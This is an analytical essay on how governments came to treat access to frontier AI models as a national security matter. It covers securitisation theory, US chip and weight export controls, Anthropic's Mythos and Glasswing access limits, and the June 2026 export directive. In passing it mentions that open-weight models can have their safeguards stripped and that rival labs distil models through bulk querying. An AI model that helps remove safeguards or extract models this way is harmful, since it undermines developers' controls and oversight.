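# Securitisation of frontier AI and the risks of heavy-handed national security control over access

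## What does it mean to securitise frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and a single model can draft a contract, write software or search a computer network for weaknesses. Governments have begun to treat these models as national security assets and to decide who may use them. Scholars of international relations call this kind of change securitisation. It happens when someone with authority presents an issue as an existential threat and others accept the claim, which makes measures outside ordinary politics legitimate.

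The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, applied the term "securitisation" to AI access in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the question of who may use frontier models is moving "from open politics into the narrower register of national security". Access means both permission to use a model and the practical ability to do so. People get access by several routes, and a government needs a different measure to close each one.

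### How people reach a frontier model

Control over access to a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Many frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell only access to the model, while others publish their weights.

The most familiar way to use a frontier model is through a chat product, a website or app where a person types a request and the developer's servers return an answer. The weights stay with the developer, which can refuse a request, suspend a user or block a whole country. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. If a bank runs its fraud checks this way, the developer knows the bank and can cut off its access, but may know very little about the bank's staff, let alone its customers. A rule about users'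 nationality is therefore hard to enforce for an API.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google host other developers' models in their data centres and sell access to their own customers. The cloud provider deals with the customer, while the developer sets the terms of use. A government can give orders to either company or regulate where the servers can be located.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run it on their own machines, strip out its safeguards, and keep it whatever the developer or a government later decides. Access can therefore be controlled only before publication or through the chips that run the model. RUSI complains that public debate has focused mostly on closed models, although some open ones now come close to them on tests of hacking ability. Results also depend heavily on the operator's skill and on scaffolding, the software that lets a model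 use tools and work through long tasks.

A developer that keeps the weights can also offer tiered access, which means giving people different models or safeguards according to how far it trusts them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is for security researchers and firms, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing serves defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. Governments that want to inspect a model, and independent evaluators who test its safety, have separate claims to access. These groups have different needs, so a rule written for one can easily shut out another.

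### From a claim about survival to an exceptional measure

The theory of securitisation grew out of a dispute over what counts as security. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the term beyond armies and borders to cover the environment, welfare or migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver objected that they had kept the old assumption that more security is always better. He proposed studying instead what happens when an official uses the word. Saying something can itself be an act, as when a person makes a promise, places a bet or names a ship. Wæver argued that when a representative of the state says "security", that too is an act, which moves an issue into a special area and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to block the danger.

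Wæver counts a harm as a security threat only if it could undermine a state's political order and its power to govern itself. Such a threat takes priority over every other issue, because a state that has lost its independence can no longer decide those issues for itself. Calling something a security threat is therefore a powerful claim, which is why people make it.

Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts. A securitising actor, usually a minister, a government or another member of an elite, declares an existential threat to a referent object, which must have "a legitimate claim to survival". The referent object is often the state, but it may be an economy, a nation's identity or an ecosystem. The declaration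 is only a securitising move until an audience, which may be the public or just other elites, accepts it. The actor can then take emergency measures that the usual rules would forbid, and the issue moves above ordinary politics, with its public debate and legal limits.

One American measure shows how the scheme applies to AI and where it gets into difficulty.

| Part of the scheme | The US export control directive of 12 June 2026 |
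|---|---|
| Securitising actor | The US government, through Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| Referent object | US national security, which officials saw at risk from a flaw in a model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit |
| Audience | Uncertain: perhaps other officials, Congress or the public |
| Exceptional measure | An order to Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

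The audience's role is hard to identify here, because a legal order binds a company whether or not the company is convinced, and nobody voted on the matter. The persuasion may have happened earlier. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, treats US export controls on semiconductors, restrictions on Chinese AI investment and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitisations, made possible by a general sense of strategic competition with China. The June directive may have relied on the same public acceptance. But it also covered citizens of allied countries, and accepting measures against China does not imply accepting restrictions on allies.

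Rita Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, offers a way round the problem. Floyd points out that the 1998 book is inconsistent, since one passage makes emergency action a necessary part of securitisation, while another requires only that someone argue that an existential threat exists in a way that would legitimise breaking the rules. Floyd's revised account requires neither an audience nor an existential threat. Securitisation succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, when that actor or someone under its instructions changes behaviour, and when the actor justifies the change by pointing to the same threat. The June directive clearly meets these conditions, because officials named a danger, Anthropic acted on their instructions, and officials gave that danger as their reason.

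Floyd's version of securitisation theory suits AI access better than the original, since many of the decisions happen out of public sight. But because it leaves out the audience, it offers no way to distinguish a public that consented from a company that merely obeyed, and that difference matters a good deal in a democracy.

### Why the founders wanted less security

Members of the Copenhagen School generally saw security as a kind of failure, what is left when normal politics has not coped, according to E-IR, a website for students of international relations. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!"

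Wæver argues that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and that those who run the state can easily do so for their own ends. A government can then change at will the rules its opponents must follow. Wæver also collects warnings that the label "environmental security" makes the state the natural provider of solutions, encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own contribution, and favours the status quo. Wæver adds that security has traditionally concerned deliberate contests between opponents, whereas pollution is mostly unintended.

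Only some of the problems frontier AI poses involve an adversary. A hostile intelligence service that uses a model to break into a power company is an opponent with intentions, and the vocabulary of threat and defence fits it fairly well. Intelligence agencies have no special skill at fixing a model that gives bad medical advice or fails in a way its developer did not foresee. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined twenty-five American statements on AI from government agencies, technical bodies and the media, and found two dominant ways of talking about it, one of which centres on threats from concrete adversaries. Where that way of talking prevails, problems without an adversary are likely to get less attention.

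The alternative is desecuritisation, which *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) defines as moving an issue out of the sphere of security. Making people safer does not achieve this by itself, because in Wæver's account a secure country still has a security problem and differs from an insecure one only in having an answer to it. An issue is desecuritised when people stop thinking of it as a security problem and so handle it through law, trade and argument.

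Wæver's main example is Europe between 1960 and 1990. The communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact with Western society as a danger to their survival, which gave them a reason to suppress it. Western supporters of détente, the policy of easing tensions, tried to remove some of the threats those governments used as excuses. Willy Brandt, who led West Germany in the early 1970s, spoke of stabilising the status quo in order to overcome it. In Wæver's view, détente did not itself cause the revolutions of 1989, when ruling elites suddenly lost the ability to call their own side to order, but it arguably softened the system enough to make such a change possible.

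Some critics reject the general preference for desecuritisation. Critical Legal Thinking cites the argument that the climate crisis is grave enough to securitise because nothing else would mobilise the necessary resources. People who expect catastrophe from advanced AI can make the same argument. Securitisation theory offers no ready answer, because it describes what people give up by treating an issue as an emergency but provides no way to judge how serious the emergency is.

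### Routine, and real threats

Critics also argue that the Copenhagen School puts too much weight on speech. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) describes security as "a kaleidoscope of practices". Police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the private firms that work for them produce security every day through databases, procedures and professional habits. They compete for budgets and territory, and much of what they do requires no announcement of an emergency. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), McDonald argues that the original framework covers only the moment of intervention and so neglects the context that makes a claim persuasive.

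These critics have a strong case on AI. RUSI notes that officials and companies now routinely call models "capabilities", that Britain has renamed its AI safety institute a security institute, and that the American counterpart has shifted its mandate towards national security. Independent evaluators have begun to work more closely with the same agencies. No single speech brought about these changes, but they mean that offices, staff and tests are already in place by the time an official declares an emergency. Research on other countries supports the critics too. *Securitising AI*, a study of the Gulf states, finds securitisation in surveillance systems and the management of large events in Qatar as well as in official language. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and argues that similar talk of AI threats leads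 to different measures, depending on each system's institutions. Chinese officials, for instance, see the threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive regulation centred on the state.

A government can securitise a danger that is real. Terrorism is real, but Critical Legal Thinking points out that it kills far fewer people each year than traffic accidents do and has still been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Wæver says of the security label that "it is also a political choice", meaning that the label may be accurate and still be a choice about how to respond. Testers can find out whether a given model can help a novice break into a hospital's network, but their results cannot settle whether the right response is a published safety requirement, a patch or a sudden order from a minister. Equally, showing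 that officials had something to gain from an alarm does not show that the alarm was false.

### A matter of degree

In the Copenhagen scheme, a securitising move either succeeds or fails. Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) instead treats securitisation as a spectrum. At one end are aircraft carrier construction and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Energy production is somewhere in the middle, as a largely civilian business in which the state takes a strong strategic interest. At the other end are microelectronics, computers and the internet, which have enormous military importance even though private companies still provide most of them.

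Leicht considers AI more securitised whenever AI capabilities, or decisions about their development, spread or use, pass from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. This definition is more practical than a single threshold because one can apply it to each kind of decision separately. A country might leave the building of models entirely to private investors and still have security officials decide who may use them. The United States was close to this position in mid-2026, when private companies still financed, owned and sold the models. In March 2025 Leicht had seen little sign of American securitisation beyond some small defence contracts, and thought that commercial incentives and a lack of political will would slow it down. Fifteen months later, RUSI cited a presidential order and a directive, both about access.

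Leicht also asks who gains from predicting securitisation. Established developers may hope that close ties with government will keep out new competitors. Defence contractors want the contracts it would bring, and some advocates of AI safety expect conservative politicians to accept rules for a strategic asset that they would refuse for a consumer product. When enough of these people call securitisation inevitable, others prepare for it, and their preparations help bring it about. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the securitising actor for AI need not be a state.

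Leicht is probably too pessimistic in calling securitisation irreversible on the grounds that secrets, contracts and budgets are hard to take back once somebody has them. Détente suggests that issues can return to ordinary politics, though it took most of three decades.

### Attention, regulation and securitisation

Much argument about AI and national security runs together three activities that have different consequences.

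Governments and companies can address AI security risks without exceptional powers, for example by testing models for hacking ability, protecting weights from theft and sharing warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mostly proposes measures of this kind. It calls for technical standards that auditors can verify, a shared library of defensive knowledge, and clearer vocabulary. Only its proposal for national deterrence strategies, in which states would signal that they will defend AI systems against adversaries, leans towards the securitised end of Leicht's spectrum. RUSI itself accepts that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects.

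Regulation can be demanding and still work through ordinary law. For example, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow the European AI Office to request documents from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. These powers are public, and developers know about them in advance.

Floyd offers a workable way to distinguish law of this kind from the exceptional measures that mark securitisation in a democracy. A measure is exceptional if it rests on new laws or emergency powers that would be permissible only because of the threat, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus on something it has not dealt with before. Export control is an old instrument, but using it to cut off foreign users of a commercial AI service is exceptional in the latter sense. The American executive order of June 2026 is harder to place. It asks developers to give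 the government early access to certain models, which sounds much like the European arrangement, and participation is voluntary. But a classified threshold determines which models it covers, so outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. RUSI also notes that the state can later require what companies now offer voluntarily.

Securitisation can work against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and finds that national security had become an argument against rules. If the country must win a race to survive, any law that might slow a developer looks reckless, and choices with several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival". Amazon's submission, for example, tied national security to open markets. The same appeal to survival can therefore be used to justify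 both a ban on foreign users and an exemption from safety law.

### What makes control heavy-handed

Control is heavy-handed if it is sudden, broader than the stated threat, unexplained, or without recourse for those it affects. These features tend to occur together. Sudden control gives users no time to find a substitute or finish work in progress. Control is broader than the threat when, for example, a concern about one country's spies leads to a ban on all foreigners. It is unexplained when those affected cannot learn the reason or the criteria, and it lacks recourse when they have nobody to appeal to and no way to correct a mistake.

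Heavy-handedness is separate from strictness. A government could require a licence for every foreign user of a powerful model and refuse most applicants without being heavy-handed, if it published its criteria, gave notice, applied the rule only to the models that pose the danger and let applicants appeal. A two-week suspension for one university would be much milder, but it would be heavy-handed if the government imposed it overnight without giving a reason.

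Securitisation does not always lead to heavy-handed control. Security officials can act narrowly and explain their decisions, and civilian regulators can be abrupt and secretive. Companies have the same failings on a smaller scale. RUSI reports complaints from security researchers that they do not understand what kind of access a developer has given them. But securitisation does make heavy-handed control more likely, because an emergency gives officials a reason to act fast and keep things secret, and officials who believe that national survival is at stake would usually rather restrict too many people than too few.

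## How did access to frontier AI become a security question?

Companies restricted access to powerful models before governments did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, but it published only a much smaller version and kept the full model's weights secret. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this decision to possible malicious uses, such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI accepted that other researchers could reproduce the results, and hoped mainly to gain time for a debate about what developers should publish. It also urged governments to start tracking how such systems spread and improved.

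Over the next nine months OpenAI released progressively larger versions and shared the largest with selected partners in AI and security research. One group of partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full weights in November, it wrote in the accompanying note, *GPT-2*, that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had already released larger models. Sceptics could later cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But two of the people credited on the original announcement, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which made a much more consequential decision of the same kind in 2026.

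### Chips and the size of the lead

The US government began with hardware. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but in September 2022 Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also argued that the restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as deny it particular items.

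Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules by citing China's use of such technology for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, and quoted an official who mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) notes that the bureau repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead at a briefing the following week. A government with that goal has a reason to withhold technology even when most of its uses are civilian.

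*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the policy to two ideas. AI safety researchers had proposed controlling computing hardware as a practical way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it. Washington policymakers, meanwhile, had become interested in choke points, which are technologies that a rival can get from only a few suppliers. The two ideas merged in 2021 and 2022, and a general worry about misuse turned into a policy aimed at China. The essay objects that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection with its military. That objection carries limited weight against Sullivan's position, which did not depend on who was using the chips at the time.

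The 2022 rules required Chinese companies to get a licence for the best American chips, but they did not regulate American models or who could query them.

### Predictions of a state takeover

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the state would soon want the models too. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could be trusted to handle the more capable AI that would follow. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitisation theory to argue that *Situational Awareness* favours national security so heavily that it resembles the most dangerous of the narratives through which great powers have failed to deal with existential threats.

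In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They called superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, "inescapably a matter of national security". Their strategy combined stronger domestic industry, controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and deterrence through the threat of sabotage. They did not expect the state to own every project, but they dismissed attempts to keep governments out as futile.

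Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes over the same period, though neither change affected who could use a model. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security".

Leicht replied to *Superintelligence Strategy* a week after it appeared, arguing that securitisation was far from certain. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht then listed several barriers to securitisation:

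- AI developers had paying customers and investors, so they did not need the state to fund them as the makers of the atomic bomb had.
- Competition between American companies already pushed them to improve their models.
- Progress on general-purpose models seemed to offer armed forces much less than it offered the economy.
- Taking over frontier development would cost the government a great deal of money, and influential technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted it to stay away.

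Leicht allowed that national security interests could outweigh all of this, especially after "some external shock".

To explain why the forecasts were so confident when the outcome was so uncertain, Leicht pointed to what leading labs, defence contractors and safety advocates stood to gain from them. Two of the three people who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* fit this account. Dan Hendrycks is a prominent safety advocate, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which had recently won a major defence contract. Leicht also suspected that some people predicted a takeover just as a vivid way of saying that AI would be important.

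The forecasts became partly self-fulfilling through many small adjustments. Smaller organisations heard the labs and leading think tanks talk about security and recast their own proposals to match. Leicht joked about the reflex, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Each organisation acted sensibly, but together they moved money, draft policies and attention towards security, and the debate shifted from whether to securitise AI to how. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since forecasters who sincerely expected securitisation would have said much the same things as those who stood to gain from it.

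### Security as a reason not to regulate

Politicians joined AI companies in using national security as an argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their shared position that winning the AI race should come first and rules afterwards. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law.

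The companies' requests were more specific. OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. Google, also citing national security, asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly, and in the same submission urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to deploying AI.

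A company can therefore ask for both closer ties with security agencies and less regulation without contradicting itself. But if Congress passes no law and companies deal with agencies voluntarily, officials who later become alarmed have no settled procedure to follow, and companies have no statute to hold those officials to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also disputes the premise that speed buys a lasting advantage. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a problem for advocates of deregulation, and equally for anyone who expects access controls to preserve a long lead.

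Chinese leaders use similar language. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and called on officials to master advanced chips and basic software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds a partly comparable easing of rules in China. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a draft requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance, but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms with the authorities, and a duty to respect "core socialist values". The Chinese state therefore had formal control over the output of public AI services well before the US government took an interest in who could use American ones.

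However, it did not run its AI companies like arms manufacturers. In March 2025 Leicht compared its involvement in AI to its support for infrastructure and car making, and thought it far less direct than its control of military contractors. By July 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li 2026) described both governments as gaining more say over when developers release frontier models and who may use them.

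### Mythos, Glasswing and Daybreak

The external shock came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for twenty-seven years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both.

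Such a model could help attackers break into systems or help defenders find the weaknesses first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by giving access to eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It also said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", language close to Sullivan's in 2022. In the terms of securitisation theory, a private company had declared the danger, proposed an exceptional restriction and applied it to its own product.

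The Pentagon and the White House had agreed on blacklisting Anthropic, which both denounced as "woke", and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Even so, government agencies were soon asking for its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

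Officials soon wanted a say in who else could use Mythos. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organisations, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were concerned about both security and computing capacity. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and others believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

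The officials' objection lasted about a month. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries would join the project, over twice the number officials had resisted. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, and expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

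OpenAI was already close to matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April it had opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers, which Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasted with Anthropic's approach. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes a wider programme for finding and fixing software flaws, which OpenAI launched days later with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle.

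In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht took Daybreak as proof that the limits on Mythos were neither a fluke nor a marketing device. But the two companies restricted different things. Anthropic withheld the whole model. OpenAI sold the underlying GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers with standard safeguards, relaxed the safeguards for verified defenders, and kept the most permissive version for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first preview of the most permissive version was mainly less likely to refuse and was not meant to be much more capable. Ordinary businesses therefore lost very little under OpenAI's approach but a great deal under Anthropic's.

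*Cut Off* also identifies a cause of scarcity unrelated to security. Every answer from a frontier model uses expensive computing power, so a developer short of chips has to ration access anyway. Some of what looks like security policy may therefore be a response to a shortage of chips, and officials' worries about Anthropic's capacity suggest that the government did not always separate security concerns from concerns about supply.

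### Which barriers gave way

The supposed lack of military value was the barrier that failed completely. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning, which commercial customers also pay for. A developer improving an ordinary product can therefore create something that intelligence agencies both want and fear.

Political reluctance also weakened. Leicht recounts in *Locked Down*, written later in 2026, that Sacks fought the first version of a presidential order on AI and cybersecurity but won only a short delay and a shorter government review of new models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had no background in technology policy, had taken up small banks' fears of cyberattacks.

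Leicht had assumed that securitisation would mean buying, building or nationalising AI, all of which cost money. Those financial barriers remained, but the government avoided them by restricting access instead. This costs the state very little, since the companies go on paying for the models and officials need only ask them to wait. Private investment and competition survived, but they did not protect the companies as Leicht had expected. *Locked Down* argues that labs which depend on vast investments and on the government's goodwill will accept a good deal of control to keep competing.

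The order of events suggests that new capability did more than talk to bring about the change. People had been predicting state involvement since 2024 without much visible effect on access, but officials who disliked Anthropic sought its Mythos model within days of the announcement. The earlier talk probably still shaped their response. In 2019 OpenAI had also called its model too risky to release, on much weaker evidence, and had decided for itself who could have access. By 2026 American officials had spent years treating AI as a contest with China, so they could immediately see Mythos as part of it. We can't tell from a single case how a government without that history would have reacted. The forecasters were also wrong, at least up to mid-2026, about the form state involvement would take. The government was influencing who could use private models but had not taken over their development.

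Leicht no longer thinks opponents can stop securitisation and calls this position "optimistic fatalism". *Locked Down* argues that security officials will not accept the assurances companies can offer, which are that theft or misuse is unlikely or would take time. States also have more power over AI than they had over the printing press or encryption software, because AI depends on chips and large data centres. Leicht expects officials to repeatedly overreach, retreat under criticism and keep part of the power they took. The optimism is a hope that civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators can share the resulting power with the intelligence services.

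This conflicts with the warning of 2025, since a well-known critic who calls securitisation certain gives others one more reason to prepare for it. But Leicht could now point to events as well as forecasts. Officials had held up the expansion of Glasswing and asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and in Leicht's account they had no legal authority to do so. The companies complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own models had begun to alarm them.

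## What powers do governments use to decide who may use a model?

US law gives officials strong authority over the sale of advanced chips abroad, but much weaker authority over foreigners' use of a model running in an American data centre. Officials still intervened in that use in 2026, partly by stretching export law and partly through requests that companies found hard to refuse.

### Chips and weights

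Chip controls are the least direct of these powers. They affect who can build a large data centre, and therefore who can train a frontier model or run one for many users, but not who can query an American model. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. After the 2022 rules on China, the Biden administration restricted sales to countries in Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Smugglers then turned to Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

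In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted nearly every country into three tiers and extended export controls to model weights. The Carnegie Endowment describes what each tier would have received.

| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Close US allies | Almost no restrictions | Companies based there could receive them under strict cybersecurity standards |
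| Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland | No licence for the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips per company per year; a national cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which a deal with Washington could double | Local companies could not receive them |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Already barred | Nobody could store them there |

The rule brought model weights under control by adding a new entry, 4E091, to the US export control list. The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and left out weights already published. This kind of threshold is convenient because officials can measure it and developers know before training whether a model will cross it. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it is a poor guide to danger. A developer can stay just under the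 threshold, better methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and cheap further training can change what a model can do.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay on the June 2026 directive, says that giving a foreigner access to a model's weights probably still counts as releasing technology, which export law can restrict. But when officials became alarmed about Anthropic's models a year after the rule was rescinded, they had no published rule that named the technology, set a threshold and specified in advance when companies needed a licence.

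### Is an answer from a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can confidentially notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026, and Bloomberg published it four days later.

Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered all foreign nationals (anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States) and companies incorporated elsewhere. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Commerce also cited a better-fitting provision of the Export Control Reform Act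 of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The letter restricted sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national anywhere. Lawyers call a release to a foreign national inside the United States a "deemed export". If a company shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in Ohio, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada. But the rule covers only releases of technology or source code, and it's far from obvious that somebody who sends a prompt to Fable 5 and reads the reply has obtained either.

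Past statements by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggest that using a model does not count as a "release" of the technology behind it. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has usually used the term to mean handing over something like source code. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and using a model closely resembles using cloud computing. The user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

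Commerce would probably reply that access allows distillation. Someone who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, so access may in time give away much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models this way, so the company would find the argument awkward to dismiss.

Harvard Law Review argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. The case for excluding model access is arguably even stronger, because someone with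 object code has the whole program, while a model's user can only use the model.

Distillation is a partial exception to this comparison. A laboratory that sends millions of prompts to build a rival model is taking something that looks much like technology, which could justify a rule against bulk querying. But the directive also applied to people who take nothing of the kind, such as a dentist in Toronto who wants help with a letter.

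The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that individual answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would resolve the difficulty over "release", because the user receives the answer. But Commerce restricted the models rather than particular answers, and it did not name any controlled items. Rozenshtein's theory would better support a narrow rule, perhaps one about help with designing particular weapons.

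Sanctions law offers no easier route. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and Commerce might argue by analogy that it can control access to a model, but the two departments act under different statutes. The Berman Amendment also bars the use of the emergency powers behind sanctions to control "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Commerce does have one advantage over Treasury, which is that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's practice of defining deemed exports as exports, and a court might allow BIS to widen the definition again.

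Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may find the case moot. If so, BIS could send another letter on the same theory, and the company that received it would have to comply before challenging it.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the states where frontier developers are based have shown "both the legal power and the political will" to decide which countries may use their models. The political will is clear enough, but the legal power is doubtful, at least over people who only use a model. The directive took effect without anyone settling that question.

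### An order that disclaims licensing

Ten days before that letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which takes a softer approach. It gave agencies sixty days to create a classified process for testing how well models can hack. That process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it.

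The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump dropped that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

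The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president gave up nothing by including this sentence, since he could not have created such a requirement without a statute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order gave the government an official test of when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need. Both points are sound. The administration was developing the means to judge models but had no legal power to act on its judgement.

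The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares the order's approach to international controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors. It also notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order does not itself define a covered frontier model, and it provides no new money for the work.

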